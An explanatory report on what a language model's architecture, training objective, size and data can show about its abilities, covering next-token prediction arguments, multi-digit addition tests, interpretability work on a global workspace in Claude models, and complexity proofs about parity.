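# What a Language Model's Architecture, Training Objective, Size and Data Show About What It Can and Cannot Do

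## What is known about a language model before it is trained, and what does "can" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Before training starts, the developers know the network's design, its training task, the number of adjustable values it has, and roughly what text it will train on. People often draw conclusions about ability directly from these facts. For example, they argue that a model cannot reason because it only learned to guess the next word, or that a network large enough to compute anything will do so with enough data. Such arguments usually skip a step, and a few of them are sound once someone supplies it. Judging them requires a rough understanding of how the model works and some care about what "can" means.

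### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. They receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the splits can fall in odd places. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that the GPT-4 tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 took "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41", which makes addition awkward.

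The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), combines it with information about the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network. For every position, attention computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted blend of their vectors to the vector at that position. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". The feedforward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

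A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same number of sequential stages whether the question is trivial or very hard. The context window limits how many tokens the model can take in at once, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. To produce a reply longer than one token, the surrounding software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each pass therefore takes in what the model has already written, so a model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) gets more sequential computation than one that answers at once.

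### Training and post-training

The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters, or weights. They start out random. During pre-training the model receives text from a huge corpus, and an optimizer changes the parameters, a little at a time, to lower this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, the x's are the tokens of a passage of length T, and p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if its probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or how the network arrives at its probabilities. The last omission matters a good deal for what one can infer from the formula.

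The product of pre-training is a base model, good at continuing text and poor at following instructions. Post-training then works on the same parameters. Developers typically begin with more next-token training, on curated examples of prompts and good replies. Then comes reinforcement learning. In the version that uses human feedback, people rank alternative replies, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the optimizer makes high-scoring replies more probable. For mathematics and code, developers can swap the reward model for an automatic check of the result. Leaving aside the penalties that developers usually add to keep the model close to where it started, the quantity to raise is now

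$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where x is the prompt, y is a whole reply sampled from the model itself, and r is its score. Pre-training compares the model, token by token, with text that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own finished reply, and any sequence of tokens that earns the score will do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that the most advanced models go through a stage that trains them to write a chain of thought before answering. "It was trained to predict the next token" is therefore a full description of a base model's training and only a partial one for the chatbots that people use.

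### Six kinds of evidence

Millière and Buckner's 2024 survey sets out the evidence that people could use in a dispute about what language models can do. The last column below, which this report adds, marks which facts are available before training.

| Kind of evidence | What it amounts to for a large language model | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | the untrained model |
| Learning objective | Next-token prediction | the untrained model |
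| Model size | 10 billion to 1 trillion parameters | the untrained model |
| Training data | Text corpora on the scale of the internet | the untrained model |
| Behaviour | Results on benchmarks and targeted experiments | the trained model |
| Representations and computations | Findings from probing the network's internal states and intervening on them | the trained model |

(The entry for the learning objective already looks dated, for the reason just given.)

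They argue that the first four rows are "often insufficient" to settle debates about capacities, because many of those debates depend on what the network acquired during training. But in their 2026 article they accept that evidence about untrained models can settle some questions, and they cite proofs from complexity theory about what a transformer can compute under stated constraints.

In principle, the first four rows and the details of the training run more or less determine what the finished model can do, but nobody knows how to work that out without running the training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of these models, describes that theory as lagging far behind the engineering, partly because parameter counts now reach the trillions and the mathematics of how such a network learns becomes intractable. The rows are therefore insufficient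 mostly because of the state of the theory, and better theory could let people predict more from them.

Test scores are also imperfect evidence of what a trained model can do. In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply the distinction between performance (how a system scores) and competence (what it has the capacity to do) to both high and low scores. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or badly for a reason unrelated to the capacity being tested, such as running out of room to answer.

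### The form of the argument

Most arguments from untrained-model evidence to a limit have this shape:

1. The system has general property G.
2. Nothing with property G can do X.
3. So the system cannot do X.

The argument is valid, and line 1 is usually uncontroversial, since few would dispute that the model is a transformer or that it was trained on next-token prediction. Whether the argument succeeds therefore usually depends on line 2, which people support in very different ways. Some give a proof that defines both G and X exactly. Others cite a record of failures, which gives reason to expect another failure but does not show that G was the cause. Others rely only on a feeling that G sounds too simple for X, which is the mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

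The parallel argument for "can" replaces line 2 with "anything with property G can do X". People often base it on the universal approximation theorem, which states, roughly, that a large enough neural network can represent any continuous function as closely as one likes. Gan and colleagues date the theorem to 1989 and call ChatGPT the definitive proof of that potential. That seems to credit the theorem with too much, since it was equally true in the three decades before ChatGPT existed. The theorem is about which functions a network would compute with some setting of its parameters, and it doesn't establish whether any training run will find that setting.

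This is also the most common mistake in both arguments. Someone shows that line 2 is true for one meaning of "can" and then reads the conclusion with another.

### Adding two 20-digit numbers

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask what people mean when they say that a model can do something. A good example is whether a language model can add two 20-digit numbers, since the correct sum is never in dispute.

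"Can" can mean that some setting of the weights performs the task, in which case the task is expressible. A public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains asks for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random test pairs. In the hand-coded category, where people work out the weights themselves, the winning entry in the spring of 2026 had ten parameters and made no errors on the test. For 20-digit sums, *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent wrote extra attention heads and neurons into two small Qwen models without training them on sums. In all ten official attempts, the altered model added correctly at every length up to 30 digits, on 100 unseen problems per length. These circuits can still fail when a carry has to travel through a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each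 sum to 9. It is therefore hard to argue that the transformer design prevents a model from adding numbers of this length.

For a task to be learnable, training on realistic data must also find such weights. In the contest category where a general-purpose training method must set every weight, the smallest perfect entry had 62 parameters, compared with ten without that requirement. This gives a fair idea of the gap between a solution that exists and one that training reaches. The data matter at least as much. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, on 25,600 practice sums of up to 12 digits. On new problems it scored 91.5% at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits, and zero beyond 20. This result comes from one training recipe with one random seed, and other data might well do better.

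People who ask whether a model can add usually mean whether a finished model adds reliably, and the answer depends on how long the numbers are. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and found that most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Many of the errors came at what they call close carries, columns that sum to 9 or 10, where the model carried wrongly or failed to carry. These errors looked roughly independent of one another, so if p is the chance of an error at each close carry, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries. If p were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a typical 20-digit sum would come out right 92% of the time and a 100-digit sum 67% of the time.

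Those models were from 2025, and newer ones do better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer models on 220 problems, a mix of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of shorter numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207, and every error was on a sum of 300 or 1,000 digits. For practical purposes these models can add 20-digit numbers, but this is still an estimate from a sample. The test had 20 problems at each length, and a model that failed one problem in seven would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

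Accuracy also depends on the type of sum, not just its length. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints on several types. The checkpoints did best, at 96.8% or higher, on sums where one carry runs across every column, and worst, between 65.6% and 73.8%, on sums whose digits only suggest a long run of carries. Any claim that a model is reliable therefore needs a stated range of inputs and a pass mark, and somebody has to choose both. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the lower one, a correct answer is practically impossible; above the higher one, the model solves the task dependably; and between them, correct answers are lucky guesses.

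Whether a model can add also depends on what help it is allowed. A teaching notebook from the University of Illinois illustrates this with 82 + 78. One tiny model has to output 160 immediately, while the other first writes that 2 + 8 is 10, carry 1, then that 8 + 7 + 1 is 16, and only then the answer. For some models, written steps don't help. In a small pilot by Rivadeneira Quintero, the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, told to reason step by step, solved none of 20 sums at 20 digits, and 19 of its replies hit the token limit with no final answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, got 26% of 35-digit sums right when it answered directly, 14% with a chain of thought, and 39% with a prompt that spelled out a recursive procedure. When a model can run code, the ability to add belongs to the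 model and the Python interpreter together. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code, usually by writing a short Python script, but still made errors when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

More test scores will not show whether the model understands addition until someone says what would count as understanding. On the demanding accounts of reasoning that Millière and Buckner describe, a thinker has to take the premises to support the conclusion, and counting correct sums does not directly test this. On more modest accounts, the system has to run a procedure that works the same way whatever the contents, which here are the digits. Whether it does is an empirical question about the network's internals. Correct sums are weak evidence of such a procedure, because with the recursive prompt, Qwen3-32B could write a stray zero into its running answer at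 every step and still finish with the right total.

### Why the inference matters for safety

People decide what to guard against partly from arguments like these. A developer who concludes from the training objective that a model cannot plan an attack on a computer network has little reason to test or monitor for that ability. If the conclusion is false, the hazard stays unguarded until there is an incident. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model can do something misdirects effort by building defences against an ability that training never produces, or by giving the model work that it will get wrong.

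The two errors also call for different senses of "can". Someone who wants to rely on a model for sums should ask how reliable it is at the lengths that will come up. Someone worried about misuse should ask what the model could do with better prompts, with tools, or after further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. Even the absence of a capability is less reassuring when the weights are public. The small Qwen model solved none of its 20-digit sums by reasoning step by step, but it solved all of them on the sealed test after the coding agent edited it, without any training.

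## Does "it only predicts the next word" show that a model cannot reason or understand?

People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" are usually giving a short form of this argument:

1. A language model does nothing except predict the next token.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next token can reason or understand.
3. So a language model cannot reason or understand.

This argument also depends on line 2, which few people state and fewer defend. Line 2 is an extremely strong claim because it has to cover every possible way of making good predictions. Suppose a doctor reads "The patient has a fever, a stiff neck and a spreading rash, so the first thing to rule out is" and has to supply the next word. She uses medical knowledge to predict it. If someone replies that she doesn't *only* predict, then "only" means "without reasoning", and line 1 assumes what the argument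 was supposed to prove.

This is the redescription fallacy, in which a critic concludes that a system lacks some capacity simply because its operations can also be described in plainer terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner point out that a piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony, and that a brain is a collection of neurons that fire, yet people think. The brain example is harder to answer, because anyone who accepts the inference for language models has to explain why it fails for brains.

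Both parallels refute the inference, but neither is evidence that a model can reason or understand. A typewriter is also a collection of small hammers, and it cannot play a chord. A low-level description can still reveal a limit. A piano's strings are tuned to one fixed pitch per key, so a pianist at the keyboard cannot slide smoothly between two notes as a violinist can. That argument works because it connects the mechanism to the particular limit. The slogan about the next word has no such connection without evidence for line 2.

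### Task, output and mechanism

"Next-token predictor" can describe a model's training task, the form of its output, or how it computes. The training task is what the model was optimized to do, which for a chatbot includes more than predicting the next token. The output is a probability for every token, and post-training doesn't change this form. But the word "prediction" fits less well after reinforcement learning, because the probabilities no longer estimate how any existing body of text continues. The computation is whatever the trained weights do to turn the incoming text into those probabilities.

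"It only predicts the next word" describes a model's training task and output format, which developers know before training begins. Reasoning, if a model does any, would be part of the mechanism that produces the output, and so would most of what people mean by understanding. The argument therefore draws a conclusion about the mechanism from facts about the task or the output.

A standard framework from the neuroscientist David Marr describes a system at three levels: the function it computes, the representations and steps it uses to compute it, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register and a child with a pencil both compute sums, but they use different steps and different physical parts. For a language model, "it predicts the next token" describes the function, and "it's just matrix multiplication" describes something close to the hardware. Neither describes the middle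 level, where recalling a stored sum differs from adding. The function limits the steps somewhat, since a system that gets unfamiliar sums right must have steps that handle them, but many different procedures can do this.

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander makes the same point with a comparison to evolution. Evolution optimized humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a maths problem is not thinking about either. Alexander concedes that the comparison is slightly off, because the counterpart of evolution is the company that designs the model. Next-token prediction corresponds more closely to something that happens within a lifetime. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain adjusts its connections to predict the next sensory input. On this view, a child learns to add partly because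 only addition lets the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

Predictive coding is still a theory, and Alexander admits to oversimplifying it. His main point doesn't depend on it, because one mechanism that differs from the criterion that shaped it is enough to show that the two needn't match. But the comparison cannot support his further claim that the middle level looks like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs. A model might add by carrying the one, as a schoolchild does, or it might get the same digits by a different method.

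In the essay's best example, the model uses an alien method. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. They found that the model represents positions along the line on curves that wind like helices through a six-dimensional space, and that it rotates these curves to compare quantities. Nobody could have inferred this from the training task. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely notes which token tends to follow the last one, though it isn't evidence of understanding.

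### What the objective leaves unexplained

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask the reader to compare two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model is very good at answering who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so next-token prediction by itself can't explain the difference.

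The networks' training data also differ, as a defender of the word "just" could point out, but that is a fact beyond the training objective. A fuller explanation would also have to cover what each network stored and how it retrieves it. The example is about explaining what the networks do, and it doesn't settle whether they understand, because a lookup table of baseball facts would also do well on no-hitters and badly on eggs.

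The three philosophers then ask why the sceptic calls the model just a token predictor and not "just a number cruncher", since the computer only does arithmetic. They answer that training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens, which makes prediction the system's function. By the same reasoning, they argue, post-training gives it further functions, such as answering questions and giving advice. They compare it with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. WD-40, by contrast, remains "just a water displacer" on this account, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers developed it to displace water and apparently never reworked the basic product for lubrication.

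That is a reasonable way to decide what to call a model, but it is less helpful for deciding what the model can do. Their own example shows this, since WD-40 lubricates quite well whatever its official function. Similarly, a base model could reason even if nobody trained it to, and a chatbot whose function is to give advice could give it without understanding it.

They also draw an analogy with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome that carries them, and a biologist who considers only genes will miss the opposing selection on the whole genome. Similarly, they argue, a model assembles text one token at a time, but a learned network of associations among many tokens makes the sentences coherent. Researchers have to test this last claim by looking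 inside trained models, however well the analogy fits.

### Shanahan's reasons for keeping the objective in view

Grzankowski and colleagues treat the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a representative of the view they oppose, and quote his remark that next-token prediction is "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. His position is much more careful than the slogan, since he explicitly declines to argue that a system built on a language model could never literally have beliefs or reason. He worries that human-like descriptions lead people to expect too much of a model where it falls short of human performance, and too little where it exceeds it. He recommends keeping the next-token objective in mind to correct these expectations.

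Shanahan gives the example of asking a model which country lies to the south of Rwanda. On his account, a model that answers "Burundi" has responded to a different question, which is what words are likely to come next given the statistics of human writing. After training on human feedback, the question also includes which of those words the raters would approve of. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word does not amount to knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan also argues that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. A model on its own has no way to check, but a larger system that consults outside sources has some way, so he finds talk of belief less misleading for models with tools, cameras or robot bodies.

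This argument has a second premise, which is open to debate. The argument depends on the model's lack of contact with the world, and hardly at all on next-token prediction. A system that produced text token by token and checked each claim against camera images would meet Shanahan's requirement. Many chatbots now search the web and run code, so his argument applies less strongly to them than to a model without such tools.

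He goes too far in claiming that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be, cannot be sensitive to the truth of the text it predicts. This is at least arguable for the Burundi example, since the model can rely only on its training text. But it looks wrong for arithmetic. If a model outputs 49 after "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" because it has added and multiplied correctly, its mechanism is sensitive to the truth in the relevant way, and this requires no contact with the outside world.

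Shanahan finds reasoning a harder case than belief because a valid inference is valid whatever its premises are about. He says that one could fully trust a pure language model's reasoning only after reverse-engineering it and finding a mechanism that follows the logic. The training objective is a reason to ask for this evidence about the trained model, but not a substitute for it.

### The rule of preferring the simpler explanation

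Sceptics can also appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Millière and Buckner adapt the rule to language models. They start from the null hypothesis that the model retrieves stored answers, like a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined, and ask whether the evidence refutes that hypothesis.

That is a good place to start because people readily see minds in fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. A person's feeling that a chatbot understood them is therefore weak evidence that it did.

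But the rule is for choosing between mechanisms, and "it predicts the next token" doesn't name one. A model could predict tokens by lookup or by reasoning, so next-token prediction is not a simpler alternative to reasoning. The simpler alternatives are lookup and shallow association between words, and both can be tested. A model that used only lookup would fail on problems that do not appear in its training text. If a model reliably solves such problems, lookup is not an adequate explanation, and its simplicity is no reason to prefer it.

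*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) recalls Robert Hinde's complaint that fear of anthropomorphism made students of animal behaviour reject many interesting phenomena, an attitude Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats dismissing models because they predict the next token as the opposite error to anthropomorphism. It argues that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, as shown by systematic generalization and multistep reasoning, but lack human-like, experiential understanding because they have no body, continual learning or stable internal state. The first claim rests on evidence from trained models, while the second also needs the disputed premise that human-like experience requires those three things.

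### Goats, gates and Greater Boston

*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026) also challenges human-like descriptions of language models. Its author, Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a small neural network inside the strategy game. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. The network learns the logical function AND, using two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs match, and one AND gate. De Wynter also proves that an idealized version of the game could perform any computation a computer can.

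In principle, then, somebody could run a language model on goats, or the residents of Greater Boston could run it by texting each other the intermediate results. The replies would be the same as when a computer runs the model, but few people would say that Boston felt empathy. De Wynter takes no side on whether language models have human-like attributes, but concludes that whatever people observe in these models is not unique to them. Researchers should therefore state what measurement would count as evidence of an attribute before they attribute it to a model.

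This is good advice. It also explains why the feeling of talking to someone is such weak evidence, since fast replies, smooth prose and a familiar chat window account for so much of that feeling. The Decoder also reports de Wynter's survey of 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, which GPT-5.2 helped to filter. In the survey, 57% of the papers assumed human-like traits in their premises. Of the 47 papers that made such traits their subject, 77% concluded that models have them. De Wynter objects that it is circular to assume that a model has fear and then set out to demonstrate it. The objection is right when the assumption guarantees the result. But researchers may also assume something to derive a prediction that could fail, which is how they test most hypotheses.

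The thought experiment doesn't show that any capacity is missing. If the people of Boston ran a model that adds, the whole arrangement would add, very slowly, and nobody would find this absurd. The same holds for any capacity that consists in what a system does. Feelings are different because the intuition about Boston is itself in dispute. Some philosophers think the right organization is enough for a mind, in any material, and others deny it. A philosopher who holds the first view can accept the "if" in de Wynter's title and still attribute mental states to both. The goats show only that a very small network runs in the game and that larger computations can be expressed in an idealized version of it.

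De Wynter would like researchers to report only what they observe, in the form "under condition X, the model produces output Y". Such reports are indispensable for studying behaviour, but they cannot always distinguish a model that reasons from one that retrieves, because the two may give the same outputs on every question anyone has asked. In those cases, researchers have to examine the model's mechanism to tell which it is doing.

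### The global workspace: from an argument about architecture to an experiment

A debate about consciousness is an unusually clear example of this. According to global workspace theory, one of the main neuroscientific theories of consciousness, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, most of them unconscious. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete to enter it. In the brain, the workspace depends on recurrent loops, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones.

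A transformer has no loops of this kind within a forward pass, since information moves through the layers in one direction. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers and, separately, Patrick Butlin and colleagues discussed the apparent lack of a global workspace as one reason to doubt that language models were conscious. They reasoned largely from the network's design, which was the evidence available then.

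Researchers at Anthropic then looked for a workspace in trained models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the idea that conscious contents are ones that people can put into words. They therefore searched the model's internal vectors for concepts that it was in a position to verbalize, whether or not it was about to do so. For each layer ℓ they computed the matrix

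$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the model's vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h with the subscripts "final" and t′ is its last-layer vector at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how a small change in the first vector changes the second. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to any one context. The researchers then multiplied an internal vector by the resulting matrix and converted the product into token scores the way the model normally does. This gives a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's internal state that a few such word-directions can capture the J-space.

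The words the lens shows could be a by-product of the computation, so the important test is whether changing the model's internal representations changes its answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer matching that alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The sum used above came from an experiment on Opus 4.5, in which the lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, at successively later layers.

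These results are hard to reconcile with the view that next-token prediction excludes intermediate steps. The model computes a concept that it does not output, then uses that concept to produce a single token. On the more modest accounts of reasoning, this is some evidence that the model reasons. It does not prove that the procedure works regardless of the contents, since at least 30% of the swaps did not give the matching answer.

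Gurnee and colleagues also tested for the other properties that the theory assigns to a workspace:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Swap a concept that the model is about to name, using only the part of the concept's vector inside the J-space, or only the rest | The new concept reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space part, against 5% with the rest |
| Control | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" topped the lens across a range of layers; telling a model to ignore a concept weakened the effect but did not remove it |
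| Broadcast | Make one and the same swap, such as France for China, under questions about capital, language and continent | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Answers about the passage's language, or about a famous author in it, changed; the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish |

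The report result is striking because the part of each concept's vector inside the J-space carried a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The selectivity result is perhaps the most informative of the four. In every version of the task, the model used the fact that the passage was in Spanish, but only some of these uses depended on the J-space. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without attending to grammar.

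How far the experiments answer the argument from architecture depends on what "workspace" means in that argument. If a workspace must by definition have recurrent loops, then a transformer's forward pass doesn't have one, and no experiment on its behaviour could change that. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They also find no clearly separate input processors, and they are unsure whether anything corresponds to "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a content into the brain's workspace. If a workspace is instead anything that makes a few contents available for report, control and reasoning, then the argument depends on the assumption that only loops can do this, and the experiments are good evidence against that assumption.

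Even the functional claim calls for caution. The lens picks out only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and swaps of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens represents them badly. The link with verbal report is partly built into the method, so the tests of reasoning and selectivity are stronger evidence. The company that makes the models ran the experiments, which cover a few Claude models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, provided useful scrutiny, though not a replication, by questioning the team during the work. They record in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their queries.

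Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Their findings concern access consciousness, a functional notion that means the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Inferring experience from these findings requires the premise that anything with the functions of a workspace has experience, which no measurement inside Claude can establish. Global workspace theory is not universally accepted, and even someone who accepts it for brains may think that experience also depends on the brain's loops or biology.

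## What has been proved about a transformer that must answer at once?

The argument that a transformer lacks a workspace because it lacks loops depends on a premise that nobody has proved. Some other arguments from architecture rest on proofs. A mathematician defines a transformer and a task exactly, then shows that no setting of the weights lets the transformer perform the task. Such a task is not expressible, and better training data cannot change that.

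These proofs concern a single forward pass, in which the model must give its answer as the next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, some long questions may need more sequential work than the layers can do. Proving this takes some care, and several of the resulting theorems show less than people claim when citing them.

### Parity

Parity is the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The string 10110 has three ones, so the answer is "odd". A person can do this for a string of any length by starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. The task is awkward for a transformer because changing any single bit changes the answer. Stacked negations ("it is not true that it is not true that...") pose the same problem in ordinary language.

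Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first explicit proofs of such limits. His strongest result is for hard attention, a simplified design in which each attention head copies information only from the position with the highest score. He showed that, for any transformer of this kind, a small fraction of the input bits can be fixed so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the input is.

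The proof removes the layers one at a time, from the bottom. For every head in the first layer, some input values would get a very high attention score. Fixing a few bits to those values makes the head attend to them, so most other bits can no longer affect it. The hard part is showing that a small set of fixed bits can do this for all the heads at once. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a few bits, and the same step is repeated for each layer above. In a long enough string, some bit that was not fixed then has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

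The same method shows that hard attention cannot check whether brackets match in strings of every length. The method does not rule out every simple pattern. A hard-attention transformer can tell whether a string consists only of ones, because a head can search for a zero and finding one is enough to answer, whereas parity depends on every bit.

Real transformers use soft attention, which blends information from many positions, and for these Hahn proved something weaker. If one symbol changes in an input of length n, the vector from which the model computes its answer changes by at most a constant divided by n. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over a string of bits computes the fraction of ones. Changing a 0 to a 1 moves that fraction from 5/10 to 6/10 in a string of ten bits, but only from 500/1000 to 501/1000 in a string of a thousand. The later layers have to use this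 shrinking difference to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even, and their fixed weights limit how much they can magnify it. The model's confidence therefore falls as the string grows, and its loss approaches that of random guessing.

Low confidence is compatible with perfect accuracy, though. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% has almost the same loss as a coin flip, yet anyone who takes its likelier answer is right every time. As Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, point out, a two-layer transformer with soft attention can in fact solve parity. So the flat statement that transformers cannot compute parity is false, although people still make it. (Whether training finds the right weights is a separate question.)

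### Circuits of fixed depth

A more general approach compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which theorists have studied for decades. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes an output bit from input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of bits, so a task on strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Two classes of tasks matter here:

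- **AC0** contains the tasks that some family solves with AND, OR and NOT gates, where the depth is the same for every n and the size grows no faster than some power of n. A gate may have any number of inputs.
- **TC0** has the same definition, except that the circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0, but it is in TC0, which adds majority gates. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test for "at least k ones". Combining "at least k" with "not at least k + 1" tests for exactly k ones, and an OR over all the odd values of k gives the parity. For four bits, the circuit checks for exactly one or exactly three ones. A longer string needs more gates, but they sit side by side, so the depth stays the same.

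Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of this field, outline the proof that ties transformers to these classes. One fixes the input length n and replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit:

1. Write every number in the network as a string of bits. Suppose that the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. For an input of 1,024 tokens, that could mean 10 bits.
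2. Replace each operation that involves only a fixed number of these numbers, such as scoring one position against another or running the feedforward network at one position. A lookup table will do, with an AND gate to recognize each row and OR gates to produce the output. A table for two 10-bit numbers has about a million rows, which is 1,024 squared. The size is therefore a power of n, and the depth does not depend on n at all.
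3. Replace the blending step of attention, which adds up n numbers, one for each position. A lookup table for this would be exponentially large, but circuits with majority gates can add n numbers at a fixed depth.
4. Stack the circuits. If one layer needs depth D, then L layers need depth L × D. Neither L nor D grows with n, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed.

The class that comes out depends on the type of attention and on the precision of the numbers:

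| How a head combines positions | Bits per number | The transformer stays within |
|---|---|---|
| It picks the single highest-scoring position | Any number | AC0 |
| It averages the highest-scoring positions, or uses softmax | The same for every input length | AC0 |
| It averages the highest-scoring positions, or uses softmax | Growing with the logarithm of the input length | TC0 |

With hard attention, majority gates are unnecessary because there is nothing to add up. With a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its weight evenly over a very long string of n symbols, because each symbol's weight of 1/n would round to zero.

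Strictly speaking, real models belong in the middle row. Their hardware uses perhaps 16 or 32 bits per number whatever the length of the prompt, so they cannot compute parity on strings of unlimited length, and this limit does not depend on any unproved conjecture. But it applies when the input is enormous compared with the precision. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a version of the result in the bottom row. They acknowledge that practical transformers use fixed precision, but note that a number of bits logarithmic in the input's length is enough to point to any position in it. GPT-3 took in up to 2,048 tokens, and 11 bits are enough to number that many positions. At such lengths, 16 bits are sufficient, so the TC0 result is the better guide.

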